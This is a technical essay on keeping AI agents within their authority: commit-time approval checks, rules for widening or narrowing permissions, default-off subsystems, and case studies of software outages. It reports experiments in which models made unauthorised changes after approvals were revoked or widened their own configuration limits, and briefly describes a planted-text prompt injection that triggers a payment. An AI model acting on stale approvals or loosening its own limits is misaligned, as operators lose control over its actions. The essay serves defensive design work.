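The final check would matter less if agents reliably noticed when an approval no longer held. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 synthetic tasks, with a prompt saying they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner of the approval or of a condition changed it, for instance by withdrawing the approval. Depending on the test, the agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model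 completed the task by making an unauthorised change when no other safeguard could stop it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

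Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety system refused many of the requests.

The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models because they could not see some changes, such as a revoked grant. Any agent that finished the task in those cases broke the rule without knowing it. But the agents could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools, and each model still completed more than half of those 14 cases without authority.

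The other columns suggest that the stronger models follow the rule when they have the facts but often do not look them up. GPT-5.6 Sol called the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and almost never overstepped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 called it in 12 and overstepped in 22. Qwen failed 15 times even with a notice, and in 12 of those failures it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

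A better model would probably check more often, but it still could not learn of a revocation made after its last check. Ordinary scoring will not reveal the problem either. On three customer-service tasks from the published benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in all three runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks every time because it checks only the final database.

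### What the final check changed

A test with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, followed two bug fixes from editing to publication. A release service outside the agent's sandbox held separate permissions for production (the live version) and staging (a trial version). In one condition, the service revoked production permission after the agent had read it, and the publishing step checked only that the code and its target were consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 12 attempts in total. Each time, the code passed its tests and reached production despite the revoked permission.

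When the publishing step also checked the permission as part of the write, no revoked write reached production, and all 12 authorised ones did. When the permission was silently revoked and the write refused, the agents published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. This is encouraging for usefulness, but the instructions had told the agents to fall back on staging, so the result does not show that they can find a permitted alternative unaided. The two smaller models rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence.

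LangChain, a library for building agents, has a built-in approval feature that pauses a tool call until a person answers. It shows the person the state at the time of the model's request, then runs the call once the person approves it, without reading the state again. In 23 runs where a relevant fact changed during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised writes. With Santos-Grueiro's check in place, the same 28 writes failed. The four larger models then read the current state before trying again, and made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

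In one LangChain case, an approval became invalid without outside interference. All five models put two writes to the same ticket in one message, and both writes were approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain applied both writes, while the protected setup refused the second.

The zeros on the protected side are limited evidence, because the checking service and the scoring apply the same policy. They show that the mechanism does what its designer specified, on tasks and policies the designer also wrote. The unprotected results are more informative because LangChain and OpenHands ran with their published code.

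#### When the approval and the target belong to different services

A ticket service can lock its own records during a write, but not another company's list of approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate services, checking the approval service again just before the write caught approvals that had already lapsed, but missed every approval revoked between that check and the write.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a short-lived, single-use pass for one exact effect. The approval service issues it after checking the approval, and the ticket service consumes it in the same operation as the write. However, a reservation can outlast the approval. If its lifetime is *t* and each clock is within *d* of the true time, a revocation may have no effect for up to *t* + 2*d*. With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the maximum delay is 1.002 seconds.

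Some outside services offer no way to combine the check and the write into one operation. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) concludes that closing the last gap between them requires the service itself to support conditional updates or transactions. *Matoi* (2026) reports this limit in a pilot with GitHub, where revoking permission locally could not stop a request already sent.

#### Delay and wrongful refusals

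Santos-Grueiro reports that the added component, CommitGate, increased the typical time for the admission check by 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy and used the same reservations. This increase is therefore the extra time for a reusable checker, not the full time for checking. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Adding a final check to a system that has none would add some part of that, which is still negligible compared with the time a person takes to answer.

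Refusals can cause problems beyond delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, only one succeeded. Its write changed the ticket's version, so the other 15 approvals no longer matched. In the LangChain tests, a change to a field that the action never read also voided approvals, because the policy tied them to the whole ticket. Narrower conditions avoid many of these refusals. In another test, approvals that depended only on relevant facts let through all nine harmless cases, while approvals that depended on a counter for the whole service blocked all nine. But if the policy's author leaves out a fact that matters, the check will pass when it should fail.

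### What the machine-checked proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also wrote a mathematical model of the system in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The proofs establish that every write in the model had a complete, valid justification when it happened, and that a reservation works once and only for its own effect. They depend on several assumptions:

- every protected effect passes through the check;
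- the check and the write are one indivisible step;
- the policy captures everything that authority depends on;
- the services sign honestly and never reuse an identifier;
- clocks disagree by no more than a known amount.

The assumption about honest signing rules out a service that attaches version 8 to approval 3, which would recreate the ticket error even though the identifiers match. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that neither prototype with separate services fully meets this assumption, so the proof that every accepted write has a live approval for the current version does not cover them. Lean did not verify the Python programs used in the experiments, or what happens when one of them crashes midway.

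### Rejecting stale work and running it again

Santos-Grueiro's condition covers the approval and the facts behind it. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, applies a similar test to everything the agent used. The agent may compute for hours from a snapshot of policies and facts, but its result is only a proposal. A central authority compares the snapshot, including the versions of the model, prompt, tools and verifier, with the current state. If an organisation has since withdrawn the model, the proposal is stale even if a newer model would have written the same thing.

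A proposal has five possible outcomes. The authority can accept it, reject it as stale, or reject it because the current verifier finds a fault. If the authority has already decided on the same effect, it returns the earlier verdict without acting again, which also handles retries after a lost reply. If the authority cannot be reached or cannot decide, the work pauses, and the agent's own machine is not allowed to decide instead.

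When an action is rejected as stale, the agent discards the attempt, fetches the current state and starts again from an approved checkpoint. This approach comes from optimistic concurrency control in databases, which lets transactions run without locks and repeats those that conflict. The agent has to repeat only the affected work. In Salas's synthetic test of approving a new supplier, a change in the tax rules invalidated the tax check, but the completed legal check remained valid. The test had only three runs, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how much work a real organisation would save.

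Salas places the decisive check slightly earlier than Santos-Grueiro does. Once the authority accepts a proposal, it records the decision and an instruction to act, and another program delivers the instruction to the outside system. A policy change during delivery does not automatically cancel the action, so an outdated approval can still take effect. However, this risk lasts only as long as delivery takes, rather than the hours that an agent may work.

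Neither design works if the agent can reach the target another way. Salas tested this by letting agents use their own credentials for eight actions. The outside system recorded 26 effects, but the authority's records, though internally consistent, contained only 18. Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight extra effects within about an eighth of a second, but only after they had happened.

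### What happens to an action while it waits?

An action may wait for a person, an unfinished check or an authority that is offline. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes three forms of waiting. A pause lasts until a stated condition resolves and may have a time limit. An escalation lasts until a person or other higher authority answers. A deferral lasts until a condition holds or a deadline passes, and then the system evaluates the action again.

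Tallam proposes that when an action is stopped at the point of taking effect, the system should save the exact request, a checkpoint of the agent's state and an idempotency token, which lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice. Permissions can still expire during the wait, because the proposed system removes each one at a set expiry time.

The system should therefore keep the saved request during the wait, but check again that it is authorized before acting on it. Suppose an agent asks on Friday to pay an invoice, a manager approves the payment that evening, and the payment system is offline until Monday. If the finance team blocks the supplier on Sunday, the Friday approval should no longer be valid, as in a similar example in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026). The system has to check the supplier again before it pays. For the same reason, it should request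 a short-lived reservation on Monday, just before the payment, rather than hold one over the weekend.

Salas applies this to agents that lose their connection. When an agent reconnects, it reports the last state it had and receives the current one. Proposals based on facts that have not changed go on to verification, and the rest start again.

Tallam's definition of a pause lets execution resume when the time limit runs out, whether or not the condition has resolved. If the system does not check again at that point, a lack of response counts as consent, as it once did in Russell's JARVIS. To fail closed, the system has to refuse the action or evaluate it again.

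### Is an outage better than an unauthorised effect?

When the authority is unreachable, pausing stops authorised actions along with unauthorised ones. The alternative is to let local machines decide from a saved copy of the rules. Salas built such a system as a fallback, and under normal conditions it made 60 commits with no stale or duplicate effects. When one machine's clock drifted beyond its allowed error, a version that relied on time alone acted about 26 milliseconds too early. When most of the coordinating servers failed, the system stayed safe but took 545 milliseconds to recover, against a target of 500. The test and the errors were small, but they show that local decisions can fail in new ways.

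Salas argues for pausing because an outage is visible and organisations already know how to manage one, whereas local decisions based on old rules can go wrong without anyone noticing. The argument is strongest for payments, deletions and messages, which may be impossible to undo. It is weaker when the delay itself does damage, since a repair agent may be most useful during a network failure that cuts it off from the authority.

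The cost comparison that decides whether a gate is worth having also applies to pausing. If one waiting action in 50 has lost its authority, pausing is worthwhile when an unauthorised effect costs more than 49 times as much as delaying a good action. (The share is invented.)

An operator can make different choices for different actions. Salas recommends central approval wherever every route to the target passes through the authority, and local decisions only for the smallest set of effects that must continue when the authority can't be reached. For a repair agent, that set might include restarting one named service but not changing its code. The operator has to define the set before the connection fails, because afterwards only the agent could decide what counts as urgent.

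## Who may widen an agent's authority, and who may narrow it?

An operator rarely sets an agent's limits permanently, because the agent may turn out to need another tool or to have one it never uses. A second asymmetry determines who may change the limits: a subsystem may tighten its own, but only the operator may loosen them.

The rules for widening and narrowing an agent's authority differ because wrongly widening it usually does more harm. A repair subsystem that gives up a permission it still needs will delay some repairs until the operator restores that permission. If it grants itself permission to edit production settings, it can do new kinds of damage before anyone notices.

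### Comparing old settings with new ones

To apply the rule, software has to order settings by how much they permit. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, gives each tool one of three stages: the agent may use it now, only after approval, or never. Each tool's permission also has a scope, such as the files it covers. One policy is at least as strict as another only if, for every tool, its scope is no wider and its stage is no looser.

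In general, let *p*ᵢ be what permission *i* currently allows and *q*ᵢ what it would allow after the change:

```
accept the agent's change = for every permission i, q_i ≤ p_i
```

For a number, "≤" means no larger. For a set of files or commands, it means the old set contains the new one. Any change that fails the test becomes a proposal for the operator.

Suppose a repair subsystem has been restarting a service too often and submits this change (the figures are invented):

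| Permission | Current | Proposed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 10 times an hour | 2 times an hour | Tighter |
| Draft code changes | Without approval | Without approval | Same |
| Edit production settings | After approval | Without approval | Looser |

The change fails because it expands one permission. Giving up eight restarts does not offset this, because the ordering provides no way to weigh restarts against unreviewed edits. If software allowed such trades, a manipulated agent could gain a dangerous permission by surrendering several worthless ones. Only someone who knows what the production settings control can judge whether the trade is sensible.

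It is safer for the software to hold the whole change than to accept the tighter half and send the rest to the operator, unless the subsystem submits the tightening separately. The subsystem may have proposed fewer restarts only because the change would also let it edit the settings. With only the tighter half in effect, it might be unable to repair anything.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) automates this comparison. A language model writes a policy for each task, listing permitted tools and arguments, and revises it as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares each revision with the previous policy. If an email reveals that the task involves posting to Slack, adding that tool expands the policy and requires approval. Restricting the posts to one recipient narrows the policy and takes effect automatically.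 On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of revisions required approval, which suggests that the rule need not interrupt people often. Such a checker must test whether the old policy already allowed everything in the new one. If it tests only whether the new set is strictly larger, it can miss a change that adds some permissions while removing others.

The design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) avoids the comparison. The owner's rules determine what is permitted, and rules added later for an agent can only narrow that. They can remove actions or lower a limit, but they cannot cancel an earlier restriction.

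Taken literally, the tighten-only rule is a ratchet, because an agent that gives up a permission for one task cannot recover it for the next. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, avoid this by separating the authority currently active from a fixed ceiling:

`active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling`

An agent can freely reduce its active authority. A change that expands any part of that authority, even if it reduces another part, must meet conditions fixed when the user granted the authority, and nothing the agent does can raise the ceiling on what was granted. If the ceiling is 10 restarts an hour, an agent whose limit has dropped to 2 may return to 10 under those conditions, but 11 requires a new grant. Zhang and Zhang prove that effects stay below the ceiling if every action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot control and that correctly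 bounds each action's effects. They have not measured how the scheme works in practice.

### Keeping the settings out of the agent's reach

None of these comparisons helps if the agent can edit the settings directly. Each condition in the combined rule protects the operator only while the agent cannot write it:

- If the agent can write the master flag, it can reverse the operator's decision to switch a subsystem off. A subsystem that is off cannot do this itself, but another part of the same agent might.
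- If it can write the policy, it can change "never" to "without approval", and the gate will then faithfully apply the wrong rule.
- If it can write the approval record, it can supply an approval that nobody gave.

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, measured how often models widen their own limits when they can. The study followed an incident in which an agent, asked to create a file, first gave itself write access to the folder. They tested an agent program that had a tool for editing its own configuration. The tests included twelve requests that could lead to a protected setting. Six named the change, and six described only a result the change would help achieve. With no protection, a GPT-5.6 model saved a wider limit in 25 of 72 cases. In the cases where the user had not named the change, widening the limit was the shortest route to the result the user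 wanted.

Written prohibitions stopped only requests phrased in similar terms. A prompt that named the protected settings reduced violations from 17 to 0 in the 36 cases where the user also named them. Where the user described only a goal, there were 10 violations with this prompt and 8 without it. With a prompt that described the forbidden effects instead, there were no violations on the goal requests and 19 on the requests that named the settings.

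Hossain and Mahmud then added a check to the editing tool that refused to save protected changes. Two models attempted such changes in 65 of 167 cases, and the tool saved none of them. The check was coded to block every protected change, so that result is expected, but the attempts show that the models do try to make them. The check covers only that tool, so an agent with command-line access could still edit the configuration file directly. The operating system therefore has to deny the agent write access to the file, for instance by giving ownership to an account the agent cannot use.

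The check also refuses when the owner asks for a wider limit in conversation, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner's message from a stranger's, so the owner has to edit the file instead. The agent cannot change five of the six protected settings at all, even to narrow them, because the tool cannot always determine whether a change loosens or tightens the limits. For example, a longer list of permitted senders loosens them, while a longer list of forbidden commands tightens them. An operator can safely let an agent tighten only those settings for which software can reliably distinguish a tighter value from a looser one.

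The operator also needs a way to withdraw permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few of the research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, though most commercial agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state between tasks, warns that a permission can outlast the consent behind it, and that usually no mechanism detects this.

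### Losing autonomy quickly and regaining it slowly

If only the operator can loosen an agent's limits, the operator needs some basis for doing so. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a "fast-down, slow-up" control law that ties an agent's autonomy to its recent results. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has one author and no standing as a standard, and it reports no trial.

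Under this law, each type of action has a required level of oversight. At the lowest level the agent acts alone, at the next it prepares the action for a person to confirm, and at the highest it stops until a person authorises it. The level depends on the pass rate, which is the share of recent checks that the agent's work passed. If the rate falls below a lower threshold, oversight rises one level immediately. Oversight stays the same while the rate is between the lower threshold and an upper one, and falls one level only after the rate has stayed above the upper threshold for a set number of review cycles.

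Suppose the thresholds are 90% and 98%, the required run is five cycles, and each cycle has 100 checks. (All the figures are invented.) A repair subsystem that starts out acting alone might have this history:

| Review cycle | Pass rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | It continues to act alone |
| 2 | 88% | A person must now confirm each repair |
| 3 | 95% | No change |
| 4 to 7 | 99% each | Four good cycles, one short of the requirement |
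| 8 | 97% | The count of good cycles returns to zero |
| 9 to 13 | 99% each | After the fifth good cycle, it acts alone again |

The subsystem lost eleven cycles of autonomy because of one bad cycle. Zagarella justifies this imbalance by arguing that missing a safety problem is usually much worse than a period of extra oversight, but also acknowledges that too long a window makes recovery from a mistaken failure disproportionately slow.

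The draft gives two conflicting rules for the fast half of the law. One passage uses the lower threshold, as in the example, and another requires more oversight after any failed check. Under the stricter rule, the one failure in cycle 1 would have ended the subsystem's autonomy, and each later cycle at 99% would contain another failure. A subsystem that passes 99% of its checks on average has only about a 0.7% chance of passing the 500 in a row needed for five clean cycles. An implementer has to choose between the rules. The threshold tolerates ten failures in 100, which may be acceptable for drafting text but is far too many for deleting records.

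The slow half must also fit the rule that only the operator loosens limits. It does if the operator sets the thresholds and the ceiling on autonomy in advance, and a component outside the subsystem applies them. Zhang and Zhang allow good performance to activate more authority below the ceiling, but never to raise the ceiling itself. They add that if the agent can produce the evidence of its own performance, the ceiling is the only firm guarantee.

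Zagarella addresses falsified evidence with a chain of signed records that reveals tampering. If the chain fails its integrity check, the controller counts every result in it as a failure. This protects past results from alteration, but a subsystem that chooses its own tasks could still raise its pass rate by choosing easy ones. An operator can guard against this by having someone else select the checks.

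### Removing a reviewer also widens authority

A new configuration can give an agent far more authority while adding almost nothing to what the system can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The study listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and identified the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one.

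| Codex configuration | Reviewer | Outcomes possible | Assistant can act alone | Assistant needs the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The user | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Auto | A language model | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Full Access | None | 599 | 599 | 0 |

Moving from Ask to Full Access makes only two more outcomes possible, but it removes the second party from 279. The share of possible outcomes that the assistant can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%. An operator who compared only which outcomes were possible would see almost no difference. Under the tighten-only rule, the change would count as a loosening because it moves outcomes from "after approval" to "without approval".

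Chen and colleagues also score each participant's authority. For each of the 599 outcomes, a participant gets 1 if it can bring the outcome about alone and ½ if the outcome needs both it and one other participant. Its score is the average. In Ask, the assistant scores (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764, and the user scores 0.233. In Auto, the model that replaces the user as reviewer scores 0.457, because it can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself. Replacing a person with this reviewer adds another participant that can act alone. An operator who wants the reviewer only to approve or refuse would have to remove its other powers.

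The scores count the actions each participant could take, not how likely or harmful those actions are. They also treat every reviewer as a separate check, even one that reviews carelessly. Ask and Auto therefore look equally well separated, although a person and a language model may catch very different mistakes.

The same method also identifies restrictions that don't reduce the possible outcomes. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a Plan configuration that blocks its usual file-editing tool, but the same 537 outcomes remain possible through other tools. The Plan configuration in Google's Gemini CLI removes command-line access, which reduces the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Because a configuration's name may mislead, an operator has to check which outcomes a change rules out to know whether it narrows the agent's authority.

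### What a sub-agent may receive

An agent can also spread its authority by starting other agents. Codex's assistants pass their permissions to the agents they start, so each new agent has the same score as its parent. In OpenCode, even the agent meant for exploring code can bring about all 537 outcomes. These extra agents increase the number of parties that can act alone without adding checks.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent may delegate more authority than it received. This is the tighten-only rule applied from parent to child. It allows a sub-agent to have as much authority as its parent, but the principle of least privilege normally calls for less. For example, a sub-agent that only summarises documents does not need the authority to change them, even if its parent has it.

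In their example of a failure, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices. One message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the task's read-only limit, and the payment service pays because the credential is valid. If the limit had been passed along with the task, the service could have refused.

Some credentials let each holder add restrictions but not remove them. This works when both sides use the same terms for operations and resources. When agents describe tasks in ordinary language, the receiving service cannot reliably confirm that "tidy up the accounts" grants less than "handle this month's invoices". Surapani and colleagues consider this problem unsolved for agents built on different frameworks.

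Sub-agents can together exceed a limit on quantity even when none has more authority than its parent. If a parent may delete 20 records and gives each of five sub-agents the same limit, the sub-agents can delete 100 in total. To prevent this, the parent has to divide its allowance among them, or all the agents have to draw on one shared count.

### When harmless permissions add up

The tighten-only rule prevents an agent's permissions from growing, but it does not ensure that the original set was safe. An operator can also approve several additions that are each reasonable but dangerous together. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts to infer relationships that none of them reveals alone. They reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the total use of information based on the original task.

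*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It labels each permission by whether it exposes the agent to untrusted input, gives it access to sensitive data, or lets it send information out or change something. No session may combine all three. Each label remains for the rest of the session, even after the agent gives up the permission.

Suppose an agent reads a web page, gives up its web access, opens customer records, and then asks to send an email. The system refuses because the agent's working text may still contain an instruction from the web page. Narrowing the agent's permissions did not remove what it had already read. Only starting a new session without that text would clear the labels.

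Labels also reduce the operator's work. The operator can label 20 permissions once, whereas nobody is likely to review each of the 1,140 possible groups of three. However, the method catches only the combinations that someone has thought to forbid.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a method that combines the policies of all the tools in a chain by keeping the strictest value of each control, so adding a tool can never relax the controls. It concludes that a reviewer can therefore assess the new tool without auditing the whole chain again. That is safe only if the existing controls already cover what the tools can do together. For example, adding an email tool may leave every control as strict as before and still give the agent its first way to send out customer records.

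Widening even a simple permission can allow a forbidden sequence of actions and block a legitimate one. *Agenra* gives the example of a task that may delete file A once and file B once. The software checks the permission for B first, then the one for A. If someone widens the permission for B to cover either file, an agent can delete A twice, using a different permission each time. But if it deletes A and then tries to delete B, the software refuses, because the first deletion used up the only permission that covered B. To judge a revision, the operator therefore has to test whole sequences of actions as well as compare the settings.

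### When narrowing does harm

The same example suggests that tightening permissions can also be dangerous, since a revised permission can stop legitimate work. Under the tighten-only rule, a manipulated agent could put itself out of service by giving up every permission it needs, without breaking any rule. An attacker could want this for a subsystem that is dangerous when off, such as one that monitors for intrusions.

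Some settings also look like permissions but impose duties. If an agent shortens the time it keeps its logs, it stores less data, but the operator loses evidence. If it stops reading a stream of alerts, it has less access but misses the alerts. The rule suits settings that only allow the agent to do something. Only the operator should be able to widen or narrow settings that require the agent to record, report or watch.

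For ordinary permissions, an operator can limit the harm by treating the restrictions an agent places on itself as temporary. When a task ends, the system restores the permissions the operator originally granted, except any the operator has since withdrawn. This loosens the current settings, but the operator authorised it in advance, and the agent never exceeds its ceiling. The system should also report each narrowing, because a subsystem that has dropped its own permissions can look the same as one that has found nothing to repair.

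## Why should a new autonomous subsystem ship switched off?

An operator can set limits on a subsystem only after learning that it exists. Until then, the developer's default determines whether it runs. An update can add a subsystem to thousands of installations overnight, and many operators never read the release notes.

### No access unless someone grants it

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the general argument for default-off in 1975 as another of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults". Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

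One reason is that nobody considers everything in a large system. Suppose an agent can take 40 kinds of action and its developers thought carefully about 37. A list of permitted actions would block the three they forgot, while a list of forbidden actions would let the agent use them.

The other reason is that faults are easier to notice in a program that grants permission than in one that excludes people. A fault in the first usually leads to a refusal, which somebody soon reports, while a fault in the second usually lets people in, which can go unnoticed because everything seems to work.

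A master flag that defaults to false applies the principle to a whole subsystem, which stays off if an operator overlooks the setting. The comparison with file access is weaker in one respect, because a mistaken refusal is harder to notice. A person who cannot open a file complains, but nobody asks an autonomous subsystem to start, so it can stay off by mistake for years. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, which leaves room to consider the default's drawbacks.

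### Release flags and kill switches

A release flag keeps new code inactive until someone enables it, often for a small group first. A kill switch instead leaves code active until someone turns it off. Datadog's *Kill Switches*, the documentation for a service that manages such settings, defines one as a true-or-false flag that is on by default.

| | Default-off release flag | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|
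| State before anyone acts | Off | On |
| When it protects | Before anyone has reviewed the feature | After someone has noticed a problem |
| What it depends on | A decision to start | Detection, and a switch that works |
| Usual lifetime | Until the rollout ends | As long as the feature exists |

With only a kill switch, a new subsystem runs unsupervised from installation until somebody notices the damage. A release flag closes that gap, but it may be useless in an emergency if the program reads it only at startup. A new autonomous subsystem needs both kinds of protection:

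`subsystem runs = someone has enabled it AND nobody has stopped it`

One master flag can provide both, as long as it starts as false and the program obeys a change without a restart.

### When the setting is missing, malformed or unreachable

A program also needs a fallback value for when it cannot read a flag. Datadog recommends "true" for kill switches, so that a connection fault does not turn a feature off. That makes sense for a shop's payment page, but in an autonomous subsystem the same fallback would let a network fault start something that no operator had enabled.

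| State of the setting | What the subsystem should do |
|---|---|
| Missing | Stay off |
| Malformed | Stay off and report the error |
| Unreachable at startup | Stay off until the program can read the setting |
| Unreachable while running | Continue for a short fixed time, then stop |

Malformed values are easy to mishandle. When Python converts text to a Boolean, any non-empty text becomes true, even the word "false". The program should therefore accept a short list of exact values as "on" and treat everything else as "off".

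The error also has to stay inside the subsystem. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a settings file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The file then exceeded the size limit of the software that read it, and the software failed, according to Cloudflare's Matthew Prince (quoted in Willison, 2025). If an agent's repair loop has a broken setting, the loop should stay off while the rest of the agent keeps working.

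A flag service can be unreachable just when operators need it. Harness, which runs such a service, reported that the service recovered slowly from an outage in June 2025 because repeated requests from clients overwhelmed it. Agents should wait for increasing, slightly random intervals before they try to reach the service again.

The last row of the table involves a compromise. A saved "on" is a remembered permission, and Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about those because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since. If an agent uses its saved value indefinitely, an operator cannot stop it once it loses contact with the flag service, but if it never uses the value, every brief network fault interrupts its work. With a limit of, say, five minutes, the agent can work through shorter faults, and a disconnected agent can keep running for at most five minutes after an operator switches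 it off.

### What an unreviewed installation stands to lose

Operators who study a subsystem will choose its setting themselves, whichever way it ships. The default matters most in installations that nobody has reviewed, so developers should choose it for those installations.

Let *p* be the chance that the subsystem does serious harm in a month, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the monthly benefit that the operator forgoes while it is off. Leaving aside smaller costs, off is the better default when

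`p × L > B`

Suppose the benefit is $200 a month and the chance of serious harm is 0.2%. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.)

| Loss from serious harm | Expected monthly loss | Benefit forgone | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $500 | $200 | Off |
| $50,000 | $100 | $200 | On |

The two defaults are equally good when the loss is $100,000. A developer does not know which installations could lose more than that, because the loss depends on what each operator has connected to the agent. If one installation in four could lose $250,000 and the others $50,000, the average is $100,000. With a larger share of high-loss installations, shipping the subsystem off is better on average, even if most operators would gain from having it on.

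The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate for a new subsystem. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.2% a month, a developer would need about 1,500 installation-months without a serious incident, such as 100 installations running for 15 months. No subsystem has that record when it ships, but a developer whose subsystem later builds one can reasonably reconsider the default.

The calculation is too favourable to "on" for two reasons. It assumes installations fail independently, but they all run the same code, so one bad input can make them all fail in the same hour. It also counts only the operator's loss, although an agent that sends messages or trades shares can harm people who never installed it.

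### Three outages in ordinary software

The following three outages are useful examples because the company or its regulator published the sequence of events in detail. None involved an AI agent, and three failures cannot show how often a default-off flag prevents an outage.

#### Google Cloud, June 2025: a feature with no flag

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, includes Google's full incident report. The failure was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within its quota.

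On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control. Engineers rolled out the code one region at a time, but it ran only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the rollout, so the new code was never tested. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed worldwide.

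The feature did have a "red-button" to turn it off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but they needed about 40 minutes from the start of the incident to apply the button everywhere. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because its restarting tasks all read the same database table at once.

The new checks had no feature flag. Google's report states that engineers would have caught the fault in staging, the company's trial environment, if the checks had been behind a flag. Google then committed to putting every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

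An off switch shortens an outage, while a default-off flag limits how many systems the outage can affect. However, Google's claim about staging holds only if engineers would also have supplied the right kind of policy there. With only the flag turned on, the trial would have been as uneventful as the regional rollout. Similarly, enabling a repair subsystem on a test machine proves little until the machine has a fault to repair.

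#### Knight Capital, August 2012: a flag with two meanings

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the cause in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

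In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and the developers intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

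Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers. This made matters worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and the incoming orders still carried the flag. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. Anyone who relies on a flag to keep old code off should never give that flag a new meaning. Knight's old code was harmless only while its flag was unset, and the flag's new meaning gave Knight a reason to set it. Restoring an earlier version of a program does not restore its flags to their earlier values, so an operator undoing a bad update should turn off the related flags first.

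Some other investors also paid or received worse prices, because in 37 stocks Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight's own losses therefore understate the total harm.

#### Cloudflare, December 2025: a fault in the off switch

The third outage, on 5 December, began when Cloudflare engineers used a kill switch to disable an internal tool for testing firewall rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was increasing the amount of each web request that its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Engineers disabled the tool because it could not handle the larger size and nobody needed it at that moment.

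Cloudflare had used this kill switch successfully before, but never on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but later code failed when it tried to read the result the rule would have produced. The fault had existed for years. The resulting outage affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and lasted about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

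Turning a feature off also runs code, so developers have to test that code on every type of thing it may have to stop. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly defends kill switches, because all systems eventually behave unexpectedly and operators then need ways to change them quickly. The outage doesn't contradict that, but it is evidence against assuming that a switch will work in a new case because it worked in earlier ones.

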